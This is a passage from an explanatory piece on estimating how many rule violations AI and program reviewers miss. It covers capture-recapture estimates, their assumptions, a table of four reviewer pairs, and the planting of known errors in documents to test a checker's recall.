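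A model from another company also makes its own mistakes. The GPT and Gemini reviewers made 1,995 findings that the scoring program counted as false. In at least 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature did not exist, possibly because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. The test does not report precision for the merged lists, so the number of false findings a second model adds is unknown. In Dong's test, using three model families instead of one more than doubled the share of correct functions that were flagged, but it also involved 20 readings instead of eight.

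### Estimating the total from two reviews

Comparing two reviewers' lists also helps estimate how many violations both missed. Few probably remain if nearly everything on one list is also on the other, but if the lists barely overlap, each reviewer must have missed many. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release one catch, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the formula for this estimate to Petersen's work on fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930, and uses it to estimate how many papers literature searches miss.

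Suppose a document has *N* violations. Reviewer A finds *a* of them, reviewer B finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists. B's recall is *b*/*N*, which is unknown because *N* is unknown. But B found *m* of the *a* violations on A's list, so *m*/*a* is an estimate of B's recall. Setting the two equal gives the formula:

*b*/*N* = *m*/*a*, so *N* = *ab*/*m*

For Ozaki's program and best model, the estimate is 31 × 36 / 27 = 41.3, and the true number is 40. Subtracting the violations already found gives an estimate of how many both reviewers missed. This simplifies to (*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*)/*m*, the number only A found times the number only B found, divided by the number both found. Here it is 4 × 9 / 27 = 1.3, and the true number is zero. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method requires only these three counts.

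The close match is only weak evidence that the method is accurate. Lists of 31 and 36 violations, drawn from the same 40, must share between 27 and 31, so the formula could only have given an estimate between 36 and 41.3.

The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The document stays the same between the reviews, and both reviewers apply the same rules.
- Every finding is real, and someone has correctly matched the findings that describe the same violation.
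- B is as likely to find a violation that A missed as one that A found.

False findings usually make the estimate too high, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If the model had added nine false findings to its 36 real ones, the estimate would have been 31 × 45 / 27 = 51.7. Many reviewers in these tests produced more false findings than real ones, so someone has to check the lists before calculating the estimate.

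The third assumption is the hardest to meet, because a violation that is hard for one reviewer to find is often hard for another. Suppose a document has ten easy violations, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds ten on average, and about 8.2 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2 = 12.2 violations, although the document has 20. The estimate is too low even if the reviewers work independently.

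Tests with answer keys show how large the error can be. The table applies the formula to published counts from four pairs of reviewers:

| Reviewers | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | True total | Estimated misses | True misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and Qwen3.5 122B, manuscript | 31 and 36 | 27 | 41 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Program and GPT-5.6 Terra, data tables | 92 and 65 | 45 | 133 | 140 | 21 | 28 |
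| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, planted errors | 56 and 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 twice, planted errors | 37 and 29 | 21 | 51 | 150 | 6 | 105 |

The estimate was reasonably good for a program paired with a model, poor for two models and useless for two weak reviews by the same model. In the last case, the formula estimated that six errors remained when there were 105. Four pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the tasks differ, but the pattern is what we would expect if paired reviewers tended to miss the same errors. Part of the shortfall for the planted errors may come from the scoring program, if it failed to recognise some errors no matter which reviewer reported them.

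Two different models can also miss the same violation because of a problem outside the models. In the network attack, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each found 25 of the 26 steps and missed the same one, because a filter had failed to extract it from the logs. The formula gives an estimated total of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25 steps, which implies that none are missing.

Small counts make the estimate unstable. If two reviewers find three and two violations, the estimate is six with one in common and three with two in common. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result. For Ozaki's figures it also gives 41.3. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* cautions that the simple estimate doesn't indicate its own accuracy, so a user should also calculate a margin of error.

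Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many bugs remain after an inspection. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies it to bug reports from large groups of testers and treats each batch of reports as a new capture. It describes versions that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find or how good testers are at finding them. These versions could correct part of the error in the example with easy and hard violations, but they can't count a violation that no reviewer can detect.

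When reviewers share blind spots and every finding is real, the estimate is best read as a minimum. An estimate that 20 violations remain is therefore a much stronger reason to keep looking than an estimate of zero is to stop.

### Planting known violations in live work

A company can also test a checker on its own documents by planting known violations in a copy, running the usual check and counting how many of them the checker reports. Suppose it finds 15 of 20 planted violations and 12 real ones. Its estimated recall is 75%, so the document probably has about 12 / 0.75 = 16 real violations, of which four remain undetected. With only 20 planted violations, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24.

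This is capture-recapture with the planted violations as the marked animals. It needs only one review, but it assumes that planted violations are as hard to find as real ones. They are often easier to find, like the stray decimals in the altered company accounts, which makes the estimate of what remains too low. The planted violations should also cover every kind of rule. GPT-5.6 Terra found many of the tables with mixed units and none with duplicated rows, so a test that planted only mixed units would have given a misleading recall. Planting too many violations could lower the recall being measured, if models find a smaller share of errors in documents that have more.

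Even crude error planting can show that a checker is unfit. Stewart-Evans and colleagues planted their 39 errors in data from a literature review they were carrying out. They entered the same objective for every source in one column, which was wrong for seven sources, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet confirmed all seven. They also inserted four random passages of text, and it flagged one. Because it caught so few of the planted errors, its approval was almost no evidence that the researchers' real entries were correct. Someone also has to use the log of planted errors to make sure that none ends up in the final document.

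If staff have time, they can read a random sample of the records that the checker did not flag, much as Blair and Maron sampled the documents that the lawyers' searches had not retrieved. This method depends on the staff recognising a violation when they read it, but not on planted violations resembling real ones or on two reviewers having different blind spots. If they read 100 of 1,000 unflagged records and find two with violations, about 20 of the 1,000 probably have one, though the true number could be from 2 to about 70. If they find none, as many as 30 could still have one.
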